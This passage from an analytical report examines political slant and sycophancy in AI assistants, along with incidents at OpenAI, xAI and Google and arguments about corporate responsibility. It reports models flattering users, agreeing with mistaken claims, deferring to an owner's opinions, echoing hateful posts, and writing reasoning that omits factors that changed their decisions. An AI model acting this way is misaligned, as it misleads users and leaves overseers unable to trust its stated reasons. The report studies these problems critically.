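| Validates the user or avoids direct advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The three kinds of sycophancy change differently during training. Giving in to objections is most common before post-training, which reduces it. Validation comes mainly from the example answers. Siding with the user's opinion, which probably matters most for opinion shifts, keeps rising until training ends. Most of the last rise came from OLMo 3, after a stage that rewarded answers a computer could check, such as solutions to math problems. Surprisingly, that stage made the model more agreeable about politics, and the table doesn't show why.

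Yang and colleagues argue that blaming a slant on ratings shifts responsibility to users, while blaming it on example answers puts responsibility on the developers who selected them. I think the contrast is weaker than this suggests, because developers also select the ratings. *From Preference Data to Personalization* examined cases where a user had made a mistaken moral claim. In one public collection of ratings, the more agreeable answer won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. In another, it lost slightly more often than it won, so a company that uses the first collection can't blame the result on human nature.

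The three models are also small. A commercial provider that gives a lot of weight to thumbs-up from live users could get much more sycophancy from ratings than these developers did, as OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update suggests.

### Rules, prompts and profiles

Companies also have AI models grade answers according to written rules, and those rules can accidentally encourage models to agree with users. The same Meta researchers had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request didn't mention sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model under each set of rules and under a matching set that favoured the opposite value.

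Models trained for a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models trained for its opposite. For supportiveness, the gap was six points. The researchers picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. Among 20 random values, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant rules can produce sycophancy, but not how often they do.

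Researchers can isolate the effect of a system prompt by keeping the model the same and changing only the text before the question. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*. They told seven open models to play characters from a collection of 200,000 short descriptions, then gave them the Political Compass Test. Adding right-wing authoritarian cues to the descriptions moved every model in that direction. Left-libertarian cues were less reliable, and three of the four smallest models moved to the right on economics. A deployer can therefore change an assistant's politics without retraining it, perhaps in a direction the deployer didn't expect.

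Information about the user can have a similar effect. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were adapting to the user and not just reacting to extra text. Web pages that the assistant finds can be tested the same way, by comparing its answers with and without them.

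### Comparing companies and languages

Outsiders who can't retrain a commercial model can still compare it with its rivals. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, many of them disputes in Asia and the Middle East. They report in the introduction that all nine leaned the same way on eight issues, but their detailed results show agreement on eleven. For example, every model favoured Ukraine in its war with Russia, and Greece in its dispute with Türkiye over the Aegean islands.

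When competing models share a slant, the most likely explanation is that they were trained on similar text. They may also have been trained on each other's output. Liu and colleagues found that a small model trained to imitate a slanted one acquired its preferences, even when the training material contained no opinion questions. Sometimes agreement between models may not reflect a slant. For example, all nine models also answered that women should have the same rights as men, which can be explained without biased training data.

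When the researchers asked about seven disputes in both countries' languages, the model changed sides depending on the language in 36.7% of cases. GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece when they asked in Greek and Türkiye when they asked in Turkish. It's hard to see why OpenAI would want this. Alali and colleagues suggest that each language brings out the views common in that language's training text, which is plausible. But sycophancy would produce the same pattern, because someone who writes in Greek is probably Greek. Asking in Turkish while claiming to be Greek would help separate the two explanations.

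DeepSeek, the only model in the study from a Chinese company, supported the Chinese government's position on all five questions about China. The other eight models mostly opposed that position, although Mistral supported it on two questions and Gemini on one. DeepSeek's answer about Xinjiang reads like an official statement, dismissing allegations of abuse as "unfounded and often politically motivated". Alali and colleagues describe DeepSeek's support as constant, but their own counts show that its position on Xinjiang changed when the question was asked in two of the four other ways.

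The main questions were in English, so the language of the prompt can't explain DeepSeek's answers. The company may have trained the model to give them, perhaps to satisfy Chinese regulators. It may also have used more Chinese text, or example answers by people who share the government's view. The comparison shows that DeepSeek did something differently from the other developers, but not what it did or why. Testing several Chinese models, including versions from before post-training, would narrow down the cause.

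### What a model's reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may omit a political bias that affected the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls unverbalised biases, which are factors that change a model's decisions but seldom appear among the reasons it writes out.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed pairs of loan applications that differed only in a detail such as the applicant's religion. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the same debts as a decisive problem in one application and as acceptable in the other.

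A model generates its written reasoning just as it generates its answer, and the reasoning may leave out some of what affected the answer. A model could favour one party by giving a respectable reason to stress whichever facts help that party, so reasoning that never mentions politics doesn't rule out a slant. The omission also doesn't show that somebody tried to hide a slant, because it can happen without anybody intending it.

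Investigators can learn more if they have access to the model itself. Christian and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to favour ten words associated with authority, then tested several ways of recovering those words from the model's probabilities before and after the change. One measure clearly did best. But they knew which words to look for and had both versions of the model, advantages that an outsider who suspects a commercial assistant of a slant usually lacks.

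### Signs of a deliberate slant

Without that access, an investigator has to rely on circumstantial evidence. Four signs make a deliberate slant more likely, though each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Why it suggests intent | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The slant appears suddenly | Somebody can change an instruction overnight | An update for another purpose had a side effect |
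| It affects one narrow topic | A general lean should affect related topics too | The model learned about that topic from a few one-sided sources |
| It suits the company's owner | The owner has a motive | Critics looked hardest at topics the owner cares about |
| Rival models don't have it | Similar web text should produce similar slants | The company used a different base model or different example answers |

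Training a model on a nonpolitical subject can change its political views in unexpected ways. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models trained to prefer either coastal or southern sports teams. The researchers expected each model to adopt its region's politics, but both became more supportive of gun rights, and both supported abortion. If a company released an update like that, many people would look for a political motive that didn't exist.

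Other signs suggest that a slant is accidental. One is that rivals' models have the same slant, probably because they share its source. Another is that the slant was there before post-training. A slant also looks accidental if it favours different sides in different languages, or pushes opinion in directions that help nobody in particular. None of these signs is conclusive, because a company can copy a rival's slant on purpose or choose its pretraining text with a political aim.

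We can use Bayes' rule to see how much a sign should change our minds. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose we start by thinking there is a 10% chance that a company put a slant into its assistant deliberately. We then learn that rival assistants have the same slant. We would expect to see that 30% of the time if the slant were deliberate and 90% of the time if it weren't. The chance that it is deliberate becomes

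(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.036,

or about 4%.

Now take a different assistant, again starting at 10%. Its answers change overnight on the owner's favourite topic. Suppose the probability of seeing this is 0.4 if somebody intended the slant and 0.02 if nobody did. The chance of a deliberate slant rises to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.69,

or about 69%.

The second result depends heavily on the 0.02. If innocent updates produced such changes 10% of the time, the answer would be 31% instead of 69%. The company may know how often its updates change political answers by accident, but outsiders can only guess. The calculation also assumes that critics chose the topic before they looked. If they searched through dozens of topics to find one that had changed, the change is much less surprising and should count for less.

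### Chosen, or noticed and left alone

Showing that a slant is very probably not an accident of training would not establish what the company knew about slants that were accidental. Two companies could have identical assistants with the same slant. The first might have wanted the slant and trained the model to have it. The second might have discovered it in testing, decided that fixing it would take too long, and released the model anyway.

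Because the assistants are identical, they have the same probability of giving any particular answer. Under Bayes' rule, evidence that is equally likely under two explanations doesn't change their relative odds, so even a million answers wouldn't help us choose between them. A third company might have noticed the lean and tried but failed to remove it with balanced ratings, and its assistant could give the same answers too.

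If researchers publicise a slant and it is still there three versions later, the company can hardly say that it never knew. But it may have decided to keep the slant or prioritised other problems. To tell which, an investigator needs the company's test results, its records of changes to training, and what its staff wrote to each other before the release.

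## Company records of incidents

AI companies seldom publish test results or staff messages while a product is doing well. Most of what outsiders know about their decisions comes from explanations the companies gave after an assistant misbehaved so obviously that users complained. These explanations can show when a company changed something, what its staff had noticed beforehand and why they went ahead. But the company under criticism writes them, and none of those below includes measurements of anyone's opinions.

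### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI's first post about its sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 didn't mention that anyone on the staff had doubts about it. Nearly everything outsiders know about the decision to release the update comes from a longer account that OpenAI published on 2 May.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It didn't report retraining the model without each change to see which one mattered, so its account is better evidence of what it decided than of what made the model sycophantic.

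Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, which answers they preferred and how much they used it. The results were favourable, but they were weak evidence because the company had just trained the model to earn good ratings. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in both the training and the trial.

The expert testers' doubts were mostly about the model's tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of those doubts but released it anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

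The shift was still unintended in the sense that OpenAI wasn't trying to cause it. Its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and nothing suggests that anyone wanted ChatGPT to fuel people's anger or encourage impulsive decisions, as the updated model did. The testers' warning that the company set aside was also vague. But OpenAI already had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, and hadn't yet built their work into its release tests. It could have foreseen the problem and didn't check for it. We can be fairly confident of that, because OpenAI had little reason to invent doubts among its testers that made the launch look worse.

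OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it knew that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. If it had left the update in place for another month, it would have knowingly accepted the flattery.

Neither account mentions consequences for anybody at OpenAI. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions, and to announce even subtle updates. It also faces lawsuits over GPT-4o, one of which became part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco in February 2026, according to the legal advocacy group Tech Justice Law. The complaint in that case alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market and that a user's psychological breakdown was a foreseeable result. A breakdown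 is a much graver injury than a changed opinion, and much easier to notice.

### Somebody edits Grok's instructions

xAI's incidents in 2025 mostly involved Grok's system prompt. In February, Grok briefly withheld responses about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. As Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported, xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.

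In the early hours of 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again, and Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about something else. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that an "unauthorised modification" had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that, according to the company, someone had got around its process for reviewing prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent unreviewed changes and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't say what had happened to the people responsible.

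If xAI's account is true, an employee, not the company, chose the slant. The company could still have foreseen it, because a very similar incident had occurred three months earlier. In both cases, users of X noticed the problem before xAI did, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

There are reasons for caution about xAI's account. Grok also questioned how many Jews the Nazis had killed, and xAI attributed that to the same modification, but it isn't obvious why an instruction about one political topic would produce doubts about the Holocaust. Outsiders also can't question the employee involved, because xAI hasn't named them.

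According to SpaceDaily, Grok wrote in a reply to one user that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to discuss the subject. xAI's statement confirms that there was an instruction, but Grok's explanation is little help in establishing whether management approved it, because a chatbot can't determine that from an instruction in its prompt.

### Instructions that did more than anyone wanted

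On 7 July 2025, at about 11 pm Pacific time, xAI updated some of the code behind Grok on X. The chatbot soon began praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI suspended its replies about 16 hours after the update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update had accidentally restored a set of old instructions. After experimenting with the prompt, staff settled on three lines as the cause. These told Grok to be unafraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging, which led it to echo whatever hatred was already in the conversation.

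xAI's tests, which no one else ran, pointed to older instructions for Grok to match the user, which would make the posts partly a kind of sycophancy. The more familiar explanation is that xAI had just given Grok permission to make "politically incorrect" claims. That permission was in place by 6 July, but the tests pointed to the older instructions instead.

The programmer Simon Willison tried to check the account against the prompts xAI had been publishing since May. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he pointed out that the line about political correctness doesn't appear in the published history. xAI may have stopped using the line before it began publishing prompts, or it may not have published everything. xAI updated the public collection by hand, so a line's absence is only weak evidence that Grok never received it.

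Someone at xAI presumably wrote the three instructions on purpose, but probably no one wanted the result. Telling a chatbot to match the tone of posts on X is plainly risky, so this is another problem the company could have foreseen. We can be less sure of that than in OpenAI's case because xAI didn't describe what testing the update went through. The company apologised, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after Grok insulted President Erdoğan, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*.

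Google had a similar problem in February 2024, when its Gemini app produced historically inaccurate pictures of people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had deliberately tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't return only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those set in a particular historical period. Google stopped the feature from generating images of people about three weeks after launch. It almost certainly didn't intend the inaccurate pictures, but trying a few historical prompts would probably have revealed them.

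### What Musk wanted

Many people assume that Grok's slant reflects its owner's wishes. The evidence for this is strong in some cases and thin in others.

The evidence is strongest where Musk complained in public and Grok's answers then changed. According to WUSF (2025), when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite subjects. In June, after Grok had described right-wing violence in America as deadlier, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and again promised a fix.

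To test what the fixes had done, *New York Times* reporters put 41 political questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents when given the one from early July. A business version of Grok, which runs without these prompts, gave much more neutral answers.

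The test is good evidence that the prompts caused the change, because the reporters varied little else. Together with Musk's promises, it indicates that the company chose to move Grok to the right in mid-2025. However, FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that answers to about a third of the questions had moved left by 11 July, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Musk is unlikely to have wanted that, so even a company that sets out to slant its assistant may cause opinion shifts that it didn't intend.

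The evidence that Musk was involved in the South African episode is much weaker. He had previously accused South Africa's leaders of "openly pushing for genocide of white people", so the instruction matched his views. But an employee who shared those views, or hoped to please the company's owner, could have written it without being asked. No published record shows Musk ordering it.

Another episode that July shows that a slant can suit a model's owner even if nobody asks for it. Grok 4, then new, was looking up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. Its published prompt told it to consult sources representing all sides and didn't mention Musk. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk’s views* gives Willison's explanation that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. The company responded by adding an instruction that answers must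 come from independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI" (Willison, 2025).

If Willison is right, this is the best example among these incidents of a tendency that was hard to foresee. But that assumes there was no hidden instruction, and the published prompts can't establish that. The tendency was also hard to foresee only the first time, because developers have now been warned that a model may defer to its owner's opinions.

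### Answers that change without an explanation

In two cases from autumn 2026, outsiders found signs of a slant or a change but had no company account to explain them.

On 29 September the Trump administration launched America.gov, a government chatbot that runs on Gemini and Grok. It told people that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, contradicting the president. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that while Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the site began to reply that it couldn't answer political questions.

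That looks like an intervention and may have been one, but Lotz (2026), in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, found a more confusing pattern the next day. At about 9:15 in the morning, the chatbot refused to tell Lotz who had won but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again. A former government technology official suggested that the question might be borderline too political for the models, so that they sometimes refuse it by chance. The two models may also behave differently, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours.

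The chatbot also kept contradicting Trump's claims about inflation, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). This fits a clumsy rule against discussing elections better than an order to protect the president from correction. The White House said only that the site "will continue to be updated". Without a dated history of the system prompt, we can't tell whether anybody changed anything, so we can't assign the case to any degree of involvement. We know even this much only because reporters asked the same questions repeatedly and kept screenshots.

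The other case concerns Grok's advice to voters, which Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University studied. In nearly 500 races, Grok recommended the Republican 92% of the time, while a GPT model leaned the other way, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so its recommendations seem to depend heavily on searching. The researchers also noticed extra instructions in some of Grok's requests that users could not see.

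Those instructions might be political or might just tell Grok how to search. Either way, they are another reason not to assume that a company publishes every prompt its model receives. The recommendations fit xAI's earlier choices, so a deliberate slant is plausible, but the company may instead have left the search tool to find conservative sources without checking the results.

### An incident in which nothing happened

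The OECD's incident monitor lists the Yale strike experiment, published in March 2026, as an incident rather than a hazard, even though GPT-4o was working normally. Nobody had changed its instructions, and OpenAI had no faulty update to withdraw.

The listing makes some sense, since harm can be gradual. But if a measured shift in opinion is enough to count as an incident, every assistant that affects opinions is causing one for as long as it is on sale, and the term no longer identifies anything a company could investigate or reverse. The monitor also relies on news articles, so it lists a slight influence only if someone runs an experiment and journalists write about it.

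OpenAI's involvement in this case is the hardest to judge. Researchers had published evidence of political leans in language models before GPT-4o came out, so the company could have foreseen a lean in GPT-4o. It may also have measured the lean and released the model anyway.

### Why slight influence leaves no record

People noticed the GPT-4o update because ChatGPT had behaved differently a few days earlier. If an assistant has always leaned slightly one way, its users have no earlier behavior to compare it with. They also have little reason to take a screenshot of an accurate summary that describes strikes a little more favorably than Wikipedia does.

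Such an effect appears only when researchers compare large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as the one in the strike experiment (*d* = 0.14), they need about 800 people in each of two groups. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the sycophantic update, so OpenAI would have needed to recruit only about one user in 300,000.

An AI company has little commercial reason to record shifts in its customers' opinions. It records ratings and usage because they help it improve the product, but it doesn't need to know what customers think about issues such as strikes. If it did find a shift, the record would be evidence that it knew. It is therefore unlikely to keep such a record unless a law or contract requires it to.

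Company incident records are a skewed sample. OpenAI, xAI and Google all explained themselves after users had complained, and users complain about behavior that is sudden, offensive or absurd. xAI explained sixteen hours of antisemitic posts in detail, but a company may never explain a slight lean in a model's answers that lasts for years, even if it changes more people's opinions.

The number of known incidents is also a poor way to compare companies, because those that disclose more look worse. The *New York Times* could recreate Grok's older behaviour partly because xAI had published its prompts, and critics of OpenAI can cite its testers' doubts because OpenAI disclosed them. A rival that had ignored similar doubts without disclosing them would look better than OpenAI.

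A company's account of an incident deserves more trust where it makes the company look worse. OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers is more credible than if it had claimed that nobody foresaw the problem. xAI's statement that an employee acted alone in May may well be true, but xAI would have had good reason to say the same if its managers had approved the change.

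## Arguments about responsibility without intent

Suppose a company trains an assistant on ordinary web text, and the assistant learns to describe strikes a little more favourably than a balanced account would. Nobody at the company wanted this or has noticed it, but readers of its summaries become slightly more sympathetic to strikers. The company probably hasn't manipulated anyone, and at first there may be nobody to blame. But it can still owe people an explanation and a correction, and if it leaves the slant in place after measuring it, it does so by choice.

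### Manipulation without a manipulator

Philosophers usually define manipulation as something done by a person who is trying to influence someone else. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines it as an attempt to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and attention falls short if the person focuses on something that matters little to the choice at hand. An AI's summary of a strike might distort a reader's attention if it emphasizes the strikers' courage and says little about the cost to the city. But if nobody was trying to cause that distortion, the summary isn't manipulation by Noggle's definition.

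Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The lean in the strike summary is covert in that readers don't notice it, but the company didn't intend it, and the assistant isn't targeting anyone's weaknesses.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that hiddenness is the wrong test for manipulation. In one counterexample, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also worries that if manipulation were defined as hidden, governments would try to stop it by educating the public instead of regulating the manipulators. The experiments in which warnings failed to protect writers from a slanted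 assistant suggest that education would not work well.

Klenk's own definition requires that a manipulator aim to make someone do, think or feel something, and disregard whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. The strike summary doesn't meet the first requirement, because the company wasn't trying to influence anyone's view of strikes.

In a later version of the account, *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) no longer requires an intention behind the influence, only a function. YouTube's "watch next" system, for example, has the function of keeping people watching. It doesn't select videos in order to show viewers reasons for watching them, so it can manipulate people even if no engineer meant it to.

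The lean in the strike summary seems to fall outside even this broader definition. It comes from the text the model learned from, not from its effect on readers' minds, so changing minds isn't its function. Sycophancy fits the definition better. If raters reward agreement, training makes the model agree more because of how agreement affects people. But the effect that drives the training is the user's approval, and any hardening of the user's opinion is a by-product. Companies also reward correct answers, so the aim of giving people good reasons explains part of what the assistant says. Klenk acknowledges the danger of a definition so broad that it counts too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

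*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised by Noggle in 2026) describes another possibility, which is to call an algorithm manipulative when its designer took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. The accusation would then depend on what the company ought to have done. That question is more useful, and we can ask it without settling what manipulation is.

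### Whether anyone is responsible

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for something only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened. Machines that learn can undermine both conditions. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, which costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do. When an accident is nobody's fault, people share the cost through taxes and insurance.

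Like the lift manufacturer, an AI company can't predict exactly what its assistant will tell a particular reader about a strike. But a lean is a tendency across thousands of answers, and the company can look for it by questioning the finished model before release. Even outsiders such as Törnberg and Schimmel have done this. Matthias also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. The responsibility gap is therefore a better excuse for a single strange answer than for a persistent lean.

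Even if the company could have known, it may be hard to find a person to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, a name from Dennis Thompson's 1980 work on public officials. One employee filtered the web pages, another wrote the instructions for raters, and a third set the weights of the reward signals. Each had a small effect on the result and couldn't see the whole. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that bureaucracies and corporations had this problem long before machine learning, though opaque models make it worse.

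The problem of many hands can excuse the employees without excusing the company. An engineer who only removed duplicate pages from the training data couldn't have known how the assistant would describe strikes, but the company combined everyone's work and could examine the result. If nobody there had the job of checking for political slant, that was a failure of management.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use "responsibility gap" for four different problems. In a culpability gap, nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own actions, like a doctor who relies on an opaque system and can't explain a diagnosis to a patient. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency. In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or are unable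 or unmotivated to fulfil it.

The duties to explain a harm, repair it and prevent it from happening again don't depend on anyone having done wrong. If a bakery sells contaminated bread because of a fault in the flour that no reasonable test would have found, we wouldn't blame the baker, but we would expect the bakery to tell customers what happened, refund them and test the next delivery.

All three apply to the company with the slightly slanted assistant. It can explain what text it used, what it tested for and what it found. If a government agency offers the assistant to the public, the agency owes citizens an explanation too, though the White House's brief comment on America.gov's changing answers suggests they may not get much of one. The company can also test the next version to prevent the same thing from happening again.

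Repair is the hardest of the three. The company can't restore readers' earlier opinions, and debriefing people right after the writing experiment didn't undo the shift. Individual readers can't tell whether the assistant affected them, so the company can't identify whom to compensate. In practice, repair would mostly mean correcting the model and publishing what the company found.

Nyholm and Lang, writing about opaque AI in healthcare, suggest that the people involved should voluntarily take on some responsibility for things they aren't strictly to blame for. This seems more promising in a hospital than at an AI company, because few companies will volunteer to answer for an effect that nobody has noticed. A patient with a wrong diagnosis is likely to come back and ask questions, but a reader who has come to view strikes slightly more favorably has no complaint to make.

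### Hilbert's five layers

In the essay *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, published in the scientific journal *PNAS* in October 2026, Hilbert argues that human intentions are present throughout machine learning, so there is always somebody to hold responsible. Hilbert is a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, and has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI.

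A machine can't learn until somebody gives it an objective. Other people then make further choices, which Hilbert arranges in five layers. The last column applies them to the strike summaries.

| Layer | What people decide | In the strike case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | What the system should optimise | To predict text, and later to earn high scores |
| 1. Training and alignment | Data, design and feedback | Which web pages and ratings to use |
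| 2. Deployment | Instructions, audience and safeguards | To tell the model to act as a "historian and teacher" |
| 3. Use | What to ask | To request a summary |
| 4. Duty of care | How to watch for harm and correct it | Whether to check readers' opinions |

Hilbert compares this to raising a child. Parents choose the language and values, schools and clubs set rules, and somebody has to step in when the child misbehaves. Hilbert assigns the fifth layer to users and operators in a table, but elsewhere in the essay also expects companies to monitor their products. When the lean is slight, most of that duty has to fall on the provider, because users can't see it.

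Hilbert argues that an AI company isn't excused by the fact that it doesn't choose each answer its assistant gives, and compares the model to a die with an enormous number of sides. A manufacturer that makes a die that can land only one way knows the result of every roll. If it makes a fair six-sided die, it chooses the odds but not the result of any roll. If rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage, the manufacturer can calculate the probability beforehand (about 1 in 1,300, not the 0.01% that Hilbert gives) and can change the design or warn the players. In the same way, an AI company is responsible for the odds it creates, including the odds of rare, harmful answers.

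A lean is more like a slightly loaded die than a rare run of numbers. Suppose a die lands on six 18% of the time instead of 16.7%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 6,000 rolls. No player will roll it that often in an evening, but a factory could do it by machine before selling the die. Similarly, an AI company is far better placed than its users to discover a lean, which is a good reason to require it to look.

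Hilbert grades blame using the levels of fault in American criminal law. From most to least serious, they are purpose (wanting the result), knowledge (being practically certain it will happen), recklessness (consciously running a serious risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed). These levels roughly match the degrees of company involvement at the start of the report. A company that orders a slant acts with purpose, and one that measures a lean and releases the model anyway acts with knowledge. A company that has read about leans in similar models and decides not to check its own may be reckless, and one that never thinks about the subject may be negligent.

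Three questions determine who is responsible for what. The first, attribution, is whether a person or company did the thing intentionally, and under what description. Our company intentionally trained a model on web text, but it didn't intentionally make readers more sympathetic to strikers.

The second question, causation, is whether a choice at that layer caused a foreseeable harm that a reasonable alternative would have reduced. Evidence from open models suggests that the training text is a likely cause of the lean. An alternative may exist, since Phan and colleagues trained a small model to be much more even-handed. But it isn't clear that a slight shift in opinion is a harm, and Hilbert's examples, which include suicides and discrimination in lending, don't help settle that. Causation is also hard to prove for any individual. Hilbert mentions an American scheme that compensates people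 for an illness if radiation exposure is at least as likely as not to have caused it. Hardly any reader of a strike summary could meet that standard, because the effect is so small compared with ordinary differences between people's opinions.

The third question is apportionment, or how to divide the responsibility. Hilbert would make each share proportional to the answers to the first two questions. These shares would be imprecise because neither answer is a number and the layers affect one another. When nobody can separate the contributions, Hilbert would make the parties jointly liable, so any one of them could have to pay for the whole harm.

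Hilbert thinks existing law can handle most cases this way but identifies four gaps:

- **Many companies may contribute to one system.** Hilbert suggests borrowing from American rules on cleaning up pollution, under which each contributor pays a share, or from the pooled funds that cover vaccine injuries and nuclear accidents.
- **Outsiders can't prove what went wrong inside an opaque model.** When a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, courts could presume a defect unless the company shows that it took adequate care and had no better design available.
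- **Some problems appear only after release.** Traditional product liability looks for a defect at the time of sale, so Hilbert wants clearer duties to monitor products afterwards.
- **Lawsuits take years.** Hilbert proposes an agency with the expertise and power to act sooner, and to require approval before release for some high-risk systems.

The second and fourth gaps matter most for a slight lean, because only the company has the training records and it may withdraw a model long before a court rules. Shifting the burden of proof would help with the records, but someone would first have to show that the lean caused harm, and none of the four proposals removes that difficulty.

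### Choosing a goal and foreseeing its side effects

Hilbert claims that the chain of human intention behind an AI system's output is "never broken", only weaker in some cases than in others. Hilbert says the chain would break only if a system could replace its objectives with ones that had no human origin, and that no existing system can do this. The claim is true if it means that people made deliberate choices at every layer, but it doesn't follow that they intended the results of those choices.

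In support, Hilbert quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they choose to reach their ends. But the lean in the strike summary wasn't a means to the company's goal, and the company would have been just as happy with a model that had no lean. Anscombe made the remark in her essay "War and Murder", which defends the distinction between what people intend and what they merely foresee. Sycophancy is harder to classify, because agreeing with users is a means of winning their approval. But training may have produced this behavior without anyone at the company choosing it as a means.

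An unbroken chain of human decisions is too easy to find to establish responsibility on its own. Any road accident can be traced back to the people who designed the car and built the road, and most of them did nothing wrong. People made every decision when researchers trained models to prefer coastal sports teams, but nobody could reasonably have predicted that the models would become more supportive of gun rights.

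Hilbert also offers a better criterion, which is whether deliberate decisions made this *category* of output a foreseeable risk. The web-text lean was foreseeable and the sports-team surprise was not, even though the chain of intention is the same in both. It is hard to decide how broad the category should be. If it is "unexpected political changes", almost everything is foreseeable, and if it is "a favourable summary of the Seattle strike", almost nothing is. A reasonable category is one that a company could write a test for, such as "describes one side of a labour dispute more warmly than the other", because the company would know what to look for.

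A company may not have chosen an outcome that it could have avoided. Hilbert cites a child-safety benchmark for avoiding emotional grooming and manipulation, on which GPT-4o scored 8%, GPT-5.2 scored 90% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 77%. Hilbert takes such differences as evidence of commercial choices. The 90% does show that OpenAI could do better than 77%, but the later drop may have been an accidental effect of another change. It would be fair to ask OpenAI why it released GPT-5.4 with a lower score, even if nobody had wanted the score to fall.

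### After somebody publishes the finding

What a company can foresee depends on what others have already found. A provider that trained a model on web text before anyone had studied political leans in models had a decent excuse for not expecting one. By 2023 researchers had published evidence of these leans and linked them to training text, so by 2026 any large provider should have known to check for them.

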